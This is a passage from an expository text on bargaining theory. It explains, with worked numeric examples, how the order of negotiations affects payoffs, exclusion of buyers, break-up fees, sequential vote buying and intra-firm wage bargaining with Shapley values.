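Larger positive externalities can reverse the supplier's choice of which retailer to bargain with first if the retailers are fairly weak. With bargaining powers of 0.4 and 0.1 and a price effect of 0.5, the supplier gets 0.68 by starting with the weaker retailer and 0.62 by starting with the stronger one. At a price effect of 1, it gets 2.23 by starting with the weaker retailer and 2.30 by starting with the stronger one. It now prefers the stronger one because the distortion in the first quantity lowers its profit too much. If the weak retailer's power is 0.2, as in the main example, the choice reverses only if the strong one's power is below about 0.41.

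The preferred order may reverse again. If quantities have an upper limit but the externality does not, the loss from the distortion is limited, and when the externality is very strong the central party again starts with the weaker partner. Knowing only that the partners help each other is therefore not enough to predict which order the central party will prefer.

### A supplier with rising costs

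Quantities can depend on the order even if the retailers don't compete with each other. Suppose they sell in separate towns, each at a price of 1 minus the quantity it sells, but the supplier's cost is half the square of the combined quantity. Each unit made for one town then raises the cost of producing units for the other. The retailers' bargaining powers are 0.8 and 0.2.

| First talk | Strong retailer's quantity | Weak retailer's quantity | Total | Supplier gets |
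|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong retailer | 0.268 | 0.244 | 0.2496 | 0.1530 |
| Weak retailer | 0.227 | 0.318 | 0.2438 | 0.1521 |

The total gain is highest, at 0.25, when each town gets a quantity of 0.25. In both orders, the first retailer gets more than this, because the last retailer bears part of the extra cost that the first delivery causes. A strong last retailer keeps most of the value of the second deal, so it also bears most of this cost. The first pair then has little reason to limit the first delivery, and the weak retailer gets 0.318.

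Starting with the strong retailer increases both the supplier's payoff and the total gained, though in this example the supplier's payoff rises by only 0.6 per cent. The same order is also better if costs rise less than in proportion to output, but the quantity agreed in the first deal is then too small instead of too large. By similar reasoning, a buyer of vaccines who values each further dose less than the last should approach the toughest manufacturer first, provided the manufacturers are otherwise alike.

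### How nearly the whole total can be lost

With positive externalities, the central party's choice of order can reduce the total gained by far more than in the retail example. Münster and Reisinger prove this with a club whose organizer negotiates with two possible members. Each can stay out, make a small investment (counted as 1) at no cost, or make a large one (counted as 2) at a high cost. Each member's benefit depends on the sum of the investments.

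The following numbers meet their conditions. Each member's benefit is 2, 4, 100 or 106 when the investments add up to 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a large investment costs 97. The strong partner has all the bargaining power in its negotiation, and the weak one has a power of 0.5. The best total is 103, which comes from one large investment and one small one, since two benefits of 100 minus the cost of 97 leave 103.

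The partner who comes last always makes the small investment, since a large one would add at most 96 to its own benefit and cost 97. A large investment can therefore only come from the first talk, where it would add 96 to each member's benefit. If the weak partner comes last, the organizer expects to collect half of that partner's extra 96, which is 48. The first pair compares 96 + 48 with the cost of 97 and chooses the large investment. If the strong partner comes last, the organizer will collect none of that partner's benefit. The first pair then compares 96 with 97 and chooses the small investment, which leaves a total of only 8.

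The organizer still starts with the weak partner. If it began with the strong partner, it would get only its fallback of 1, which is half of the 2 that the weak partner would gain as the sole member. Beginning with the weak partner gives it an even chance of collecting that partner's benefit of 4, for an expected gain of 2. As a result, the group loses 95 of the 103. The loss approaches 100 per cent as the benefits of small investments shrink towards zero.

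The example needs a benefit that jumps at a particular level of investment, and a strong partner with nearly all the power (above 0.99 with these numbers). It also assumes that no one can pay for a place in the order. If payments were allowed, the strong partner would compensate the organizer for the 1 it loses by putting that partner first, because the partner gets 52 by coming first and 4 by coming last.

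The first contract could also prevent the loss by requiring an extra payment only if the second deal goes ahead, as in the last section. The total is then the same in both orders, and the central party starts with the weaker partner whether the externalities are positive or negative. In the club example, the total would be 103 and the organizer would get 51.5. Münster and Reisinger leave such clauses out of their main model because they are hard to enforce and, between a supplier and competing retailers, usually illegal. A simple promise to deal with nobody else is more often legal, but it does not change the preferred orders.

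### More than two partners

For yes-or-no deals, the landlord's rule extends to any number of partners who differ only in power. The central party should go from the weakest partner to the strongest when externalities are positive, and in the reverse order when they are negative. Münster and Reisinger show that the central party gains by swapping any two consecutive partners who are in the wrong order.

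Suppose that three shops have bargaining power of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, and that each neighbor adds 25 to a shop's earnings of 100. The landlord gets 219 by bargaining with the weakest shop first and the strongest last, and 189 by doing the reverse. If each neighbor instead reduces a shop's earnings by 25, the landlord gets 81 by starting with the weakest and 111 by starting with the strongest.

Münster and Reisinger extend the result on quantities to many partners only when there are no externalities and the deals are linked through the central party's own costs or benefits. In that case, the central party should start with the strongest partner. When there are also externalities, swapping two partners can change the quantity in every other deal, and Münster and Reisinger offer no general rule.

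In *Cooperative Wi-Fi Deployment*, a mobile operator pays to install Wi-Fi at several venues so that its own network carries less traffic. The venues are equally strong bargainers, but their deals differ in value. The more traffic the operator has already moved to Wi-Fi, the less it gains from moving more. Each venue either gets Wi-Fi or doesn't, and the venues do not affect each other directly, so the order can matter to the operator only if making some deals stops others from being worthwhile.

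The two-venue example from the first section shows how this happens. Suppose the operator's benefit is the square root of the traffic it moves. A large venue would take 16 units at a net cost of 3, and a small one 9 units at a net cost of 1.5. The large venue alone is worth 4 − 3 = 1, the small one alone 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, and both together only 5 − 4.5 = 0.5. Whichever venue comes first therefore gets the only deal. Starting with the small venue is better for the operator and raises the total from 1 to 1.5.

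With more venues, the operator should begin with those worth equipping even without the benefit of moving traffic, in any order. Venues that are never worth equipping can go last, also in any order. The venues in between are harder to order because their value depends on which others already have Wi-Fi. If one of them moves at least as much traffic as another and has at least as high a net benefit apart from moving traffic, it should come earlier. If they can't all be ranked this way, the operator may have to compare every possible order of the middle group.

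The researchers simulated 30,000 markets with five venues each. On average, the operator earned 19.8 per cent more with the best order than with the worst, and 9.2 per cent more than with a random order. In the most extreme case, the best order earned it 45.3 per cent more than the worst. But the simulated costs were high enough that no venue was worth equipping in all circumstances. In further simulations, the gap narrowed as venues that were always worth equipping became common.

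### Talking to both partners at once

The central party could send a delegate to each partner at the same time instead of choosing an order. Each delegate and partner then negotiate without knowing how the other talk is going, and they assume it will succeed.

For yes-or-no deals with equal bargaining power, each partner gets half of what its deal adds to the other one. The coffee suppliers in the last section, whose brands were worth 80 each alone and 100 together, would get 10 each. The shop would keep 80, compared with 65 in sequential talks. The printer and ink suppliers, whose products were worth 30 each alone and 100 together, would get 35 each. The shop would keep 30, compared with 40 in sequential talks. If the printer and ink suppliers both make final offers, each asks for 70, the amount its product adds to the other. The shop's two delegates accept, and the shop pays 140 for goods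 worth 100.

Gao, Iosifidis and colleagues (2014), in *Bargaining-based Mobile Data Offloading*, found the same pattern for substitutes. In their model, an operator pays the owners of existing Wi-Fi access points to carry some of its traffic. The owners earn more in sequential talks than in simultaneous ones, and in sequential talks those who bargain earlier earn more, but the order makes no difference to the operator. The operator's costs rise steeply with traffic, as in the example of the two towns, yet the amounts of traffic do not depend on the order, because Gao and colleagues hold each amount at the level that maximises the total gain, even if another talk fails. This in effect turns every talk into a yes-or-no decision. If the parties could choose the amounts, the first pair would want to move away from that level.

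Applying the model of Münster and Reisinger to the three supplier examples gives the following payoffs, with the total for all parties in brackets.

| Link between the deals | Strong retailer first | Weak retailer first | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival products | 0.209 (0.326) | 0.146 (0.317) | 0.144 (0.320) |
| Products used together | 0.264 (0.941) | 0.399 (0.913) | 0.400 (0.889) |
| Rising costs only | 0.153 (0.250) | 0.152 (0.244) | 0.156 (0.250) |

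Each retailer's knowledge of the other talk explains the first two rows. In sequential talks, the second retailer knows if the first talk has failed, and if so, it pays for the prospect of selling alone. In simultaneous talks, a retailer expects the other to be in the market even if the other talk has failed. That expectation weakens the supplier's fallback if the retailers are rivals and strengthens it if they help each other. When positive externalities are small and nothing else links the deals, the supplier always does better with simultaneous talks than with either order. Its advantage in the second row is tiny. Simultaneous talks also give the smallest total of the three in that row, because neither pair counts the benefit that its quantity brings to the other retailer.

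With rising costs, simultaneous talks lead to the best quantities, 0.25 for each town, because each pair bears the full extra cost of its own delivery. Simultaneous talks also bring the supplier slightly more than talks held one after the other, in either order. But if the weak retailer's power were below about 0.14, the supplier would do better to negotiate in sequence, starting with the strong retailer.

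Earlier papers comparing sequential and simultaneous talks reached different conclusions for different settings. In *Bilateral Monopolies and Incentives for Mergers*, Horn and Wolinsky (1988) studied a union that negotiates wages with two competing firms. According to Münster and Reisinger, the union always prefers sequential talks, which matches the result for rival retailers. In *The Timing of Contracting with Externalities*, Möller (2007) gave the central party all the bargaining power and found that it prefers sequential contracts only if its deals have a large enough effect on partners who do not sign. With that power, the central party leaves each partner no more than the partner could get by refusing, so it can gain from timing that makes refusal less attractive.

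## The case that order decides who is left out

When a seller has fewer items than there are buyers, at least one buyer goes without. In the 10-and-8 example, this was always the buyer whom the seller planned to meet second, even if that buyer valued the item more. The example assumed that the seller could not return to a buyer after a failed talk. Abreu and Manea (2024) drop this assumption in *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers*. In their model, the seller picks one of the remaining buyers at the start of each round, and a coin toss decides whether the seller or that buyer names a price. If the other accepts, the buyer leaves with an item. Otherwise the seller can pick any remaining buyer in the next round, including the same one, so a refusal only causes a delay.

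### One item, with the right to return

With one item and two buyers who value it at 10 and 8, the 10-buyer now almost always gets it, at a price close to 8. If the seller always went to the 10-buyer, the two would settle at 5. But the 8-buyer, expecting nothing, would then accept any price below 8, so the seller would do better to switch. The seller can't always go to the 8-buyer either, because the 10-buyer would then accept any price below 10. The seller therefore has to choose between them at random, with probabilities that make both buyers equally profitable.

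If money received one round later is worth 1 per cent less, the seller goes to the 8-buyer only about 2.8 per cent of the time and earns 7.92 on average. As the rounds get shorter, the chance of a visit to the 8-buyer falls towards zero and the price rises towards 8. Even a tiny risk of losing the item makes the 10-buyer pay that much, because the buyer would face that risk again after every refusal, while another round loses the seller very little.

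The seller thus gets more with the right to return than in either fixed order, where it got 7 and 6.5. The total is close to 10, as much as in the fixed order that starts with the 10-buyer. In general, under the outside option principle, the price is the larger of half the higher value and the full lower value.

The 10-buyer gets the item even when the seller bargains badly with that buyer. Suppose the seller has a bargaining power of 0.2 against the 10-buyer and 0.8 against the 8-buyer. If the seller could bargain with only one of them, it would choose the 8-buyer and get 6.4 instead of 2. With the right to return, it sells to the 10-buyer for about 8.

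All this assumes that people's behavior depends only on who still wants an item and what has happened in the current round. Abreu and Manea point out that without this assumption, the price can be above or below 8 even with one item and two buyers, and the item may go to the wrong buyer.

### Two items and three buyers

Now suppose the seller has two items and faces three buyers who value an item at 4, 3 and 1. After one sale, two buyers compete for the remaining item, and the rule above sets its price. The table shows the prices in an equilibrium where the seller might approach any of the three first.

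| First sale | Price | Second sale | Price | Seller gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-buyer | 2.5 | 3-buyer | 1.5 | 4 |
| 3-buyer | 2 | 4-buyer | 2 | 4 |
| 1-buyer | 1 | 4-buyer | 3 | 4 |

The seller earns 4 in total whether it sells the first item to the 1-buyer or the 3-buyer. If the 3-buyer buys first, it pays 2. The 4-buyer's only remaining rival is then the 1-buyer, who would pay too little to push the price above half of 4, so the 4-buyer also pays 2. If the 1-buyer buys first, it pays only 1, but the 3-buyer remains as a rival and the 4-buyer has to pay 3.

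If the seller asked for more than 2, the 3-buyer would refuse, even at the risk of missing out, and gamble that the seller would not turn to the 1-buyer in the next round.

When the players are very patient, this market has three kinds of equilibrium.

| Likely first buyer | Seller gets | 4-buyer gets | 3-buyer gets | 1-buyer gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-buyer (50%), 3-buyer (25%) or 1-buyer (25%) | 4 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 6.5 |
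| 3-buyer, almost certainly | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| 4-buyer, almost certainly | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 7 |

In the top row, there is a 25 per cent chance that the 1-buyer gets an item instead of the 3-buyer, which reduces the total from 7 to 5. The seller gets 4 in all three equilibria, so it has no reason to prefer one that avoids this loss. The 4-buyer and the 3-buyer do have preferences, because each does best when the other almost certainly buys first.

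When the buyers' values are 3, 3 and 1, one equilibrium gives the lowest-value buyer an item half the time. When the values are 5, 4 and 3, Abreu and Manea show that no equilibrium reliably gives the items to the two buyers with the highest values, even when the players are very patient. The right to return therefore guarantees an efficient result for one item but not for two.

In each of these equilibria, at least two buyers have some chance of coming first, even if one chance is tiny. The seller would get less if its choice were predictable. Suppose it were certain to stay with the 3-buyer until they agreed. It could not reach the 4-buyer without that agreement, so the 3-buyer could also demand half of the seller's proceeds from the later sale. The two would split 3 + 2 = 5 equally, leaving the seller with 2.5 instead of 4. By the same reasoning, the seller would get 2.75 if it were bound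 to start with the 4-buyer and 2 if it were bound to start with the 1-buyer.

### What the seller can earn

Abreu and Manea derive a general formula for the seller's payoff. Let q be the number of items, and let a(1) be the highest value among the buyers, a(2) the next highest and so on. If there are more buyers than items, then the seller's payoff, as the players become very patient, approaches the largest value of

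[a(1) + … + a(k − 1)]/2 + a(k + 1) + … + a(q + 1)

over all k from 1 to q + 1. In other words, one lists the q + 1 buyers with the highest values and strikes one off. Those ranked above the missing buyer pay half their value, and those ranked below pay all of it. With values of 4, 3 and 1 and two items, striking off the 4-buyer gives 3 + 1 = 4, striking off the 3-buyer gives 2 + 1 = 3, and striking off the 1-buyer gives 2 + 1.5 = 3.5. The seller therefore gets 4.

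The proof shows that the seller can earn this much and no more. The list has one buyer too many, so the lowest-ranked buyer on it gets nothing in equilibrium, like the 8-buyer earlier, and accepts any price below full value. Once that buyer has an item, the next-lowest buyer is in the same position. The seller can continue up the list this way, skip one buyer, and then sell to the rest for at least half their value. Those buyers can't hold out for more than half, because the seller names the price as often as they do and can also turn to another buyer.

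To see why the seller can't earn more, take the highest-ranked buyer who is not certain to get an item. Every buyer ranked higher is certain to get one, so they can refuse an offer without risking being left out, and they pay at most half their value. At least one sequence of sales the seller might follow leaves out the uncertain buyer. In that sequence, the seller gets at most half the value from the higher-ranked buyers and at most the full value from the others. A seller who chooses among sequences at random must expect the same payoff from each, so this limit also applies to the seller's overall expected payoff.

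The formula also shows which buyers risk being left out. If one choice of k is strictly the best and the players are patient enough, every buyer ranked above k is certain to get an item at half their value, while the buyer ranked k and those below might miss out. For example, with two items and values of 10, 3 and 2, the best choice is to strike off the 3-buyer, which gives 5 + 2 = 7. The 10-buyer is certain to get an item for about 5, and the other two compete for the second. The buyer struck off usually still gets an item. The 3-buyer does so almost every time in this example, as does the 4-buyer, who is struck off when the values are 4, 3 and 1.

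In the actual talks, the seller can improve its alternative by selling to a low-value buyer and keeping a better one in reserve. A simpler guess treats that alternative as fixed and has each buyer served pay half their own value or the full value of the best buyer left over, whichever is more. With values of 4, 3 and 1, this gives only 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

According to Abreu and Manea, the simpler formula does apply in a model by Ho and Lee, where a separate representative handles each sale and can threaten only to replace the assigned buyer with an outsider. Suppose there are four items, and five buyers who value an item at 3, 3, 3, 3 and 2. Under Ho and Lee's rules, the seller gets 8, or 9 if it first destroys an item, because the outsider is then a buyer who values an item at 3. A seller who negotiates every sale itself gets 11, and would get less if it destroyed an item.

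### Leaving one buyer out on purpose

If the seller has enough items for everyone, no buyer risks missing out, and each pays half their value. The seller then earns 4.5 from three buyers with values of 4, 3 and 2. But if the seller can commit to selling only two items, the formula gives 3 + 2 = 5. The seller gains 0.5, while the total value shared between the seller and the buyers falls from 9 to at most 7, so the buyers together lose at least 2.5.

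The seller should not say in advance who will be left out. If it ruled out the 2-buyer at the start, the other two would no longer have a rival and would pay 2 and 1.5. If it committed to a single sale, it would earn only 3. Abreu and Manea prove that no commitment to exclude at least one buyer does better than committing to leave out exactly one and deciding along the way who it will be.

This holds even in large markets with very different buyers. Suppose that ten buyers value an item at 100, ten at 10 and ten at 1, for a total of 1,110. A seller who serves all of them gets 555, but one who leaves out a single buyer gets 1,010. Leaving out one buyer of each type, so that the others compete within their type and pay in full, would bring in at most 900 + 90 + 9 = 999.

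The seller gains by committing to leave one buyer out unless every buyer values an item at least as much as all lower-ranked buyers combined. With values of 4, 3 and 1, the seller gets 4 whether it serves two buyers or all three. If the lowest value were even slightly above 1, the seller would gain by committing to serve only two.

The commitment has to hold after the last planned sale, when the seller still has an item and a buyer willing to pay for it. If buyers expected the seller to sell that item too, they would no longer fear missing out, and the seller's payoff would fall back to 4.5. A visible, fixed limit, such as a smaller production run, may be more convincing than a promise. The same theory applies to one buyer and several sellers. Abreu and Manea mention health insurers, which often offer plans that cover only a narrow network of hospitals.

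### Starting with the supplier who won't get the order

The central party may also start with a partner it does not intend to trade with. Marx and Shaffer studied a buyer who negotiates with two sellers in turn. They found that when it is efficient to buy from only one, the buyer never does worse, and may do better, by starting with the less efficient seller. By contrast, in the 10-and-8 example, which had no special contract terms, starting with the less valuable partner lowered both the central party's payoff and the total.

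Suppose a factory needs one machine. After production costs, a deal with the efficient supplier is worth 10 and a deal with the other supplier is worth 8. All parties have equal bargaining power, and the factory can't return to a supplier after talks with it fail. The factory first signs a contract with the less efficient supplier that lets it either buy the machine at 0.5 above cost or pay a break-up fee of 2.5 and buy elsewhere. When the factory meets the efficient supplier, it has an alternative worth 8 − 0.5 = 7.5. A deal with the efficient supplier is worth 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 after the fee, so that supplier has to sell at cost.

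| Contract with the first supplier | First talk | Factory gets | Efficient supplier gets | Other supplier gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sale | Efficient supplier | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Simple sale | Other supplier | 6.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Break-up fee allowed | Efficient supplier | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Break-up fee allowed | Other supplier | 7.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

In the last row, the efficient supplier makes the machine and earns nothing, while the other supplier earns 2.5 without making anything. The fee lets the first pair share the full 10 whichever supplier the factory starts with, so the order affects only the factory's fallback in the first talk. That fallback is 5 if the efficient supplier is still to come and 4 if only the other supplier remains.

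Marx and Shaffer (2010), in *Break-up fees and bargaining power in sequential contracting*, found that the first seller's payoff rises with the second seller's bargaining power as well as with its own. In the factory example, for instance, if the efficient supplier had a bargaining power of 0.8, the factory would expect only 2 from dealing with it alone, so the factory would have more to gain from signing with the other supplier first. That supplier would then get 4 instead of 2.5. They also found that the second seller's payoff falls as the first seller becomes stronger and, in some cases, even as the second seller becomes stronger.

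An up-front payment combined with a low price has the same effect as the break-up fee. The factory could pay the less efficient supplier 2.5 at signing for the right to buy the machine at 2 below cost. This right is worth 10 to the factory, so the efficient supplier must again sell at cost, and the other supplier never has to deliver at a loss. Marx and Shaffer (1999), in *Predatory accommodation*, studied a similar arrangement for a retailer that stocks substitute products from two suppliers. One supplier's below-cost price helped the retailer take profit from the other without driving that supplier out. They found the practice could raise or lower total welfare.

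These contracts may be unenforceable or illegal. The fee of 2.5 is five times the profit that the less efficient supplier would lose if the factory bought elsewhere. Common-law courts are not supposed to enforce such penalties, though they often do. Chu, Rong and Zheng (2018), in *RFQ, Sequencing, and the Most Favorable Bargaining Outcome*, note that below-cost prices under an exclusion clause violate antitrust laws against predatory pricing.

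A break-up fee can also keep out an efficient second supplier if the factory and the first supplier do not know how efficient the second is when they set the fee. Suppose the first supplier's deal with the factory is worth 8, and the second's is equally likely to be worth 10 or 8.5. The factory learns which only when it meets the second supplier. If the fee exceeds the first supplier's profit on a sale by 2, the first supplier and the factory together get 10 half the time and 8 otherwise, or 9 on average. If the fee exceeded that profit by only 0.5, the 8.5 deal would also go ahead, but the pair would get only 8.875 on average. They therefore prefer the larger fee, and half the time the first supplier gets the order even though the second is more efficient.

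A threat of exclusion can work even if the buyer never carries it out. Chu and colleagues describe the managers of American drug insurance plans, who decide which drugs a plan covers. When Gilead refused to lower the $84,000 price of a course of its hepatitis C drug, Express Scripts, the largest of these managers, signed an exclusive contract with Gilead's rival AbbVie. Yet each manager excludes only dozens of drugs.

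In their own model, which rules out prices below cost, a buyer wants goods from two competing suppliers and asks both for quotations before choosing which to negotiate with first. Both suppliers want to go first, because an exclusion clause in the first contract can limit what the other supplier earns. They compete to go first by lowering their quotations. In equilibrium, the buyer accepts both offers and excludes neither supplier.

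### When nobody is worth a visit

In the first section, unequal visit costs led the seller to sell to the wrong buyer. Raskovich shows that when all visits cost the same, the central party never trades with the wrong partner, but it may not trade with anyone.

Suppose a buyer has a bargaining power of 0.3 and could gain 10, before paying any price, from each of several identical suppliers. The buyer expects to get 3 from a negotiation, so if a visit costs 4, it stays at home, although a deal would be worth 6 after the cost of the visit. More suppliers would not help, because the buyer would expect to lose money on each visit. The suppliers would gain by promising a lower price in advance, but without such a promise none of them makes a sale.

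If visits are cheap enough, the buyer trades with the first supplier it meets, and the others affect the price only because the buyer could go to them instead. With equal bargaining power and free visits, the expected price is 2.5 if there are two suppliers and 1.25 if there are three. A merger between two of the three would therefore double the expected price, even if one of them would never have made a sale.

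### Buying votes one at a time

Partners who miss out in these markets get nothing, but in politics those left out may end up worse off. Chen and Zápal (2022), in *Sequential Vote Buying*, study a leader who needs a certain number of votes from a committee whose members all oppose a policy. The leader approaches them one at a time with final offers and can't return to anyone who refuses. If the policy passes, it harms every member, including those the leader never approached.

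Suppose a committee has three members, who would lose 2, 3 and 6 from a policy that needs two votes. The leader would gain 6 and promises payments that fall due only if the policy passes. The leader does best to start with the member who would lose 6, not with the two who would lose less. If that member refuses, the leader can still buy the other two votes for 5, which is less than the leader's gain of 6. Refusing would therefore only delay the policy, so the member accepts almost nothing. If a loss one round later counts 1 per cent less, the payment is 0.06. The leader then needs one more vote, which either remaining member could provide, and the member who would lose 2 accepts 0.02.

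If the leader started with the 3-member and was refused, only the votes of the 2-member and the 6-member would be left. Buying both would cost 8, more than the leader's gain, so the policy would fail. The 3-member could therefore demand the full 3. By starting with the 6-member, the leader pays 0.08 to pass a policy that leaves the committee with a loss of 11, and the 3-member gets no payment.

If the leader's gain were 8.5, buying the votes of the 2-member and the 6-member for 8 would be a credible alternative. The leader could then start cheaply with the 3-member and finish with the 2-member, and the 6-member would get no offer. The leader's gain thus determines both the order and which member gets nothing.

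With a gain of 4, the leader can't pass the policy by promising payments, because even the two cheapest votes would cost 5 if both members held out for their full losses. But it can pass the policy by paying the 2-member about 2 up front. Since that money is gone whatever happens next, the leader would still find it worthwhile to pay the 3-member 3 for a gain of 4. The 6-member therefore can no longer stop the policy and again accepts almost nothing. If the leader had only promised the 2, it would have just 2 left to gain from passing the policy, so it couldn't credibly threaten to pay the 3-member 3.

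Chen and Zápal suggest that this explains why lobbyists often approach legislators who strongly oppose them, and why interest groups buy political favors for far less than the favors are worth to them, a puzzle known as the Tullock paradox. A low price for votes is therefore poor evidence that the opposition is weak.

However, the model has only one buyer of votes, and the leader makes every offer. The leader must also have enough money to carry out its threat. In the example with a gain of 6, it spends only 0.08. But with a budget below 5, it could not buy the other two votes if the 6-member refused, so the cheap deal would fail.

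## Whether earlier agreements can be reopened

Most of the results so far assume binding deals, so later talks can't change what the central party has already agreed. Employment contracts are seldom binding in this way. An employee can usually resign and an employer can usually dismiss them, so either side can demand new terms before the work begins. Order seems unlikely to matter in such cases, because if the loss of one worker reopens everyone else's wage, no worker appears to gain from having signed first.

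Labor economists had a theorem to support this belief for almost twenty years, but it turned out to be wrong. *Intra-firm Bargaining under Non-binding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1996) presented the theorem in a study of a firm that bargains with each of its workers separately. When a breakdown reopens earlier deals, the order of negotiations can matter more than it does when deals are binding.

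### Wages that nobody wants to renegotiate

Suppose a firm produces nothing without workers, 12 with one worker and 20 with two. The workers are identical and could earn nothing elsewhere. If one leaves, the firm has no time to train a replacement. Until production starts, either the firm or a worker can reopen talks about that worker's wage. In *Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts*, a forerunner of the 1996 article, Stole and Zwiebel (1993) looked for wages that neither side would want to change. They assumed that the firm and each worker split equally what they gain by staying together.

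With one worker, output is 12, and the firm and the worker get 6 each. With two workers, output is 20. If one left, the other would reopen the talks and get 6, leaving the firm with 6. If both stay and earn w each, the firm has 20 − 2w, so it gains 14 − 2w by keeping either worker, and that worker gains w by staying. These gains are equal when w is 14/3, or about 4.67, which leaves the firm with about 10.67.

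These payoffs are the three parties' Shapley values. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed this way of dividing a group's output. A member's Shapley value is the average increase in output when that member joins the group, taken over all possible orders in which the members could join one at a time.

| Order of arrival | Firm adds | Worker A adds | Worker B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, A, B | 0 | 12 | 8 |
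| Firm, B, A | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| A, firm, B | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| B, firm, A | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| A, B, firm | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, firm | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 10.67 | 4.67 | 4.67 |

The orders of arrival are only a way to calculate the shares and are unrelated to the order in which the firm talks to its workers. Shapley proved that only this rule meets all of his conditions. The rule must treat interchangeable members alike and divide the whole output among those who contribute to it. If the group takes on two separate projects, each member must get the sum of what the rule would pay them for each project alone.

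Roger Myerson showed in 1980 that the Shapley value also follows from a condition closer to bargaining, which he called balanced contributions. Any two members must stand to lose the same amount from each other's departure. In the example, a worker who leaves loses 4.67, and the firm loses the same amount because its payoff falls from 10.67 to 6. Stole and Zwiebel's equal splits impose this condition, which is why they lead to Shapley values.

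The Shapley value is a poor guide to markets in which some partners end up without a deal. *Bargaining for Revenue Shares on Tree Trading Networks* (2013) gives the example of a seller with one item and two buyers who value it at 12 and 6. The Shapley values are 7 for the seller, 4 for the first buyer and 1 for the second. The second buyer never gets the item but still has a value of 1, because the Shapley value averages what each party adds across all six orders of arrival. That buyer adds 6 when the order is seller, second buyer, first buyer, and nothing in the other five.

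### A queue of workers

Stole and Zwiebel also wanted to show that explicit negotiations would lead to these wages. In their model, the workers form a queue. The firm and the first worker take turns making offers, and each refusal carries a tiny risk that the talks collapse. If they agree, the firm moves on to the next worker. If the talks collapse, that worker leaves for good, all earlier agreements lapse, and the firm starts again from the front of the queue with the remaining workers. The firm pays the wages only once it has an agreement with everyone still there.

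In the 1993 paper, Stole and Zwiebel wrote that the outcome was "independent of the order chosen". They made the same claim in Theorem 2 of the 1996 article, that every worker gets the Shapley value regardless of their place in the bargaining order.

In *Intra Firm Bargaining and Shapley Values*, Brügemann, Gautier and Menzio (2019) solved the game and found that workers who bargain earlier earn more. Suppose the firm produces 12 with one worker and 20 with two, and has agreed to pay the first worker w. If it also agrees with the second worker, it has 20 − w left before paying that worker. If they fail to agree, the first agreement lapses, and the firm bargains again with the first worker and gets 6. The surplus from the second agreement is therefore 14 − w, and the second worker gets half of it. Each extra dollar for the first worker lowers the second worker's wage by 50 cents, so it costs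 the firm only 50 cents.

The firm's fallback in the first talk is also 6, because if that talk fails it has only the second worker. At a wage of w, the first worker gains w and the firm gains 7 − w/2. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of these gains, which gives a wage of 7. The second worker then gets 3.5 and the firm 9.5. Stole and Zwiebel had instead set the two gains equal, so that w = 7 − w/2 and the wage is 4.67. But an equal split is the Nash solution only if a dollar for one side costs the other side a dollar, and in the queue this is true only in the talk with the last worker.

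The same logic applies to the haggling. Suppose the firm and the first worker were about to settle at 4.67, so that each would lose 4.67 if the talks collapsed. The worker could gain another dollar by holding out, while the firm would save only 50 cents by resisting, so the worker has more reason to risk a collapse. The two are equally willing to risk it only at a wage of 7, where the worker has twice as much to lose as the firm.

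Brügemann and colleagues extend the result to any number of identical workers. Let G be the output of all n workers, minus what they could earn elsewhere and minus the profit the firm would make with n − 1 workers. The i-th worker in the queue gets the outside wage plus G/2^i, and the firm gets its profit with n − 1 workers plus G/2^n. With Shapley values, the firm and every worker each get 1/(n + 1) of the gains.

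If a third worker raises output from 20 to 24, G is 24 − 9.5 = 14.5, and the three wages are 7.25, 3.63 and 1.81. The Shapley value would give each worker 3.33. The third worker adds only 4 to output, but the first worker earns more than before because paying the first of three workers an extra dollar costs the firm only 25 cents.

If the order of negotiations were random, the average wage would still differ from the Shapley value. With two workers, the firm gets 9.5 whoever bargains first, so each worker would expect 5.25 rather than the Shapley value of 4.67. If firms negotiate with their longest-serving employees first, the order might also help explain why seniority raises pay.

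### Binding deals and deals that lapse

The next table compares these payoffs with those from binding deals, using the method of the second section and equal bargaining power.

| Rule | First worker gets | Second worker gets | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding deals | 5 | 4 | 11 |
| Earlier deals lapse after a breakdown | 7 | 3.5 | 9.5 |
| Shapley values | 4.67 | 4.67 | 10.67 |

If deals are binding, the firm owes the first wage even if the second talk fails. That wage therefore doesn't affect the second surplus, and the firm bears its full cost. If a breakdown in the second talk cancels the first deal, the firm pays the first wage only if the second talk succeeds, so a higher first wage leaves less for the firm and the second worker to share. This change from binding to cancellable deals widens the gap between the two workers from 1 to 3.5.

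Brügemann and colleagues studied identical workers, but the same steps work for two workers with different skills. Suppose one would produce 12 alone, the other 8 alone, and the two together 18. With binding deals, the firm gets 9.5 in either order. If earlier deals lapse after a breakdown, it gets 8 by starting with the more productive worker and 8.5 by starting with the less productive one.

| First talk | More productive worker gets | Less productive worker gets | Firm gets |
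|---|---|---|---|
| More productive worker | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Less productive worker | 4.5 | 5 | 8.5 |

The worker who bargains first gains twice as much from an agreement as the firm does, so the firm prefers to bargain first with the worker it could more easily do without. In this example, the firm cares about the order only because a breakdown reopens earlier deals.

### Two ways to restore equal wages

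Brügemann and colleagues changed one rule of the queue game to make the wages equal. In the original game, a worker can refuse offers indefinitely without losing their place. In the new version, called the Rolodex game after the rotating card file, a worker who turns down the firm's counteroffer goes to the back of the queue, and the firm turns to the next worker who has no agreement. Every refusal still carries a small risk that the worker leaves for good, in which case all agreements lapse and the talks start again.

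A worker who refuses a counteroffer will now bargain last, after the firm has agreed on a wage with the other worker. In the example with outputs of 12 and 20, the last worker's wage is found by subtracting the other worker's wage from 14 and halving the result. The firm has no reason to offer the first worker more than this, so both earn the same wage w, where w = (14 − w)/2, which again gives 4.67. An extra dollar for the first worker still costs the firm only 50 cents, but that worker can no longer take advantage of it.

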